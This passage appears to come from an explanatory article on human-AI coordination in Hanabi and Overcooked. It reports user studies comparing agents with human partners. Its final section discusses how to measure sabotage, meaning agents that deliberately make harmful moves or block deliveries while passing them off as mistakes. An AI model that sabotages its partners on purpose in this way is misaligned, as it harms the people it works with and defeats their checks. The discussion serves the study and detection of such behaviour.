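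The researchers found no significant difference in score between the agents (p = 0.709). People scored higher in their second set of three games with either agent, so they were probably still learning. But they clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, found easier to understand and considered the better player. Mental workload was the only comparison in which neither agent did clearly better. Some people found the other-play agent undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

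Experienced players were especially negative about the other-play agent, while novices rated it and SmartBot about equally. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with the other-play agent, but all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and only 35 with SmartBot.

The study tested one agent of each type, and 19 of the 29 participants rated themselves as experienced, so it does not show that people in general prefer hand-written programs. The lack of a significant difference in scores also does not prove that the agents were equally good, because individual scores varied widely and the games used different decks. Still, score does not easily explain the preference, given the answers of the people who did best with other-play. People also gave the lower-scoring agents better ratings in Jha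 and colleagues' Overcooked study.

Later trials added a comparison with skilled human partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compares two agents trained on human data with a group of human experts, as Hanabi partners for a range of unfamiliar people. Each expert had played for more than 500 hours. To hide which players were agents, the researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before moving, longer when they were less certain.

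Both agents outscored the experts overall. They generally did better with less experienced partners, but experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. An average over all human partners would hide this difference, just as the average of a cross-play matrix hides separate conventions. The groups were small, and playing with strangers was unusual for the advanced players too, since they mostly play with people they know.

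### The missing measure of sabotage

The three benchmarks report scores and, in some cases, how well agents predict human actions, but none reports a general rate of sabotage. In OvercookedV2, a wrong delivery carries the same penalty whether the chef misunderstood a signal or meant to lose points. Existing measures of sabotage are specific to each game, such as how often an agent plays cards known to be unplayable, or how long it stays on a penalty square.

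A general measure could count an action as sabotage if another action was better in every state the agent's observations allow and with every partner in a chosen set. It would catch Bob saying "dog" when he sees a cat, and a player choosing D when C is always better. But, like the Hanabi count, it would miss a saboteur who plays unhinted cards.

Judging actions by their average result would catch more of these cases, but the average depends on what the agent should believe about the hidden state. If the tester calculates that belief from the stranger's policy, an honest agent with the opposite lamp code looks like a saboteur. If the tester uses the training partner's policy, a real saboteur's history may be impossible under it, leaving the belief undefined.

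Rates of bad moves are also hard to compare across games, because the same rate could do very different amounts of damage in each. One bad move can end the four-checkpoint game, while a Hanabi team can lose two lives and keep playing, and a chef must keep blocking the plate dispenser to stop deliveries.
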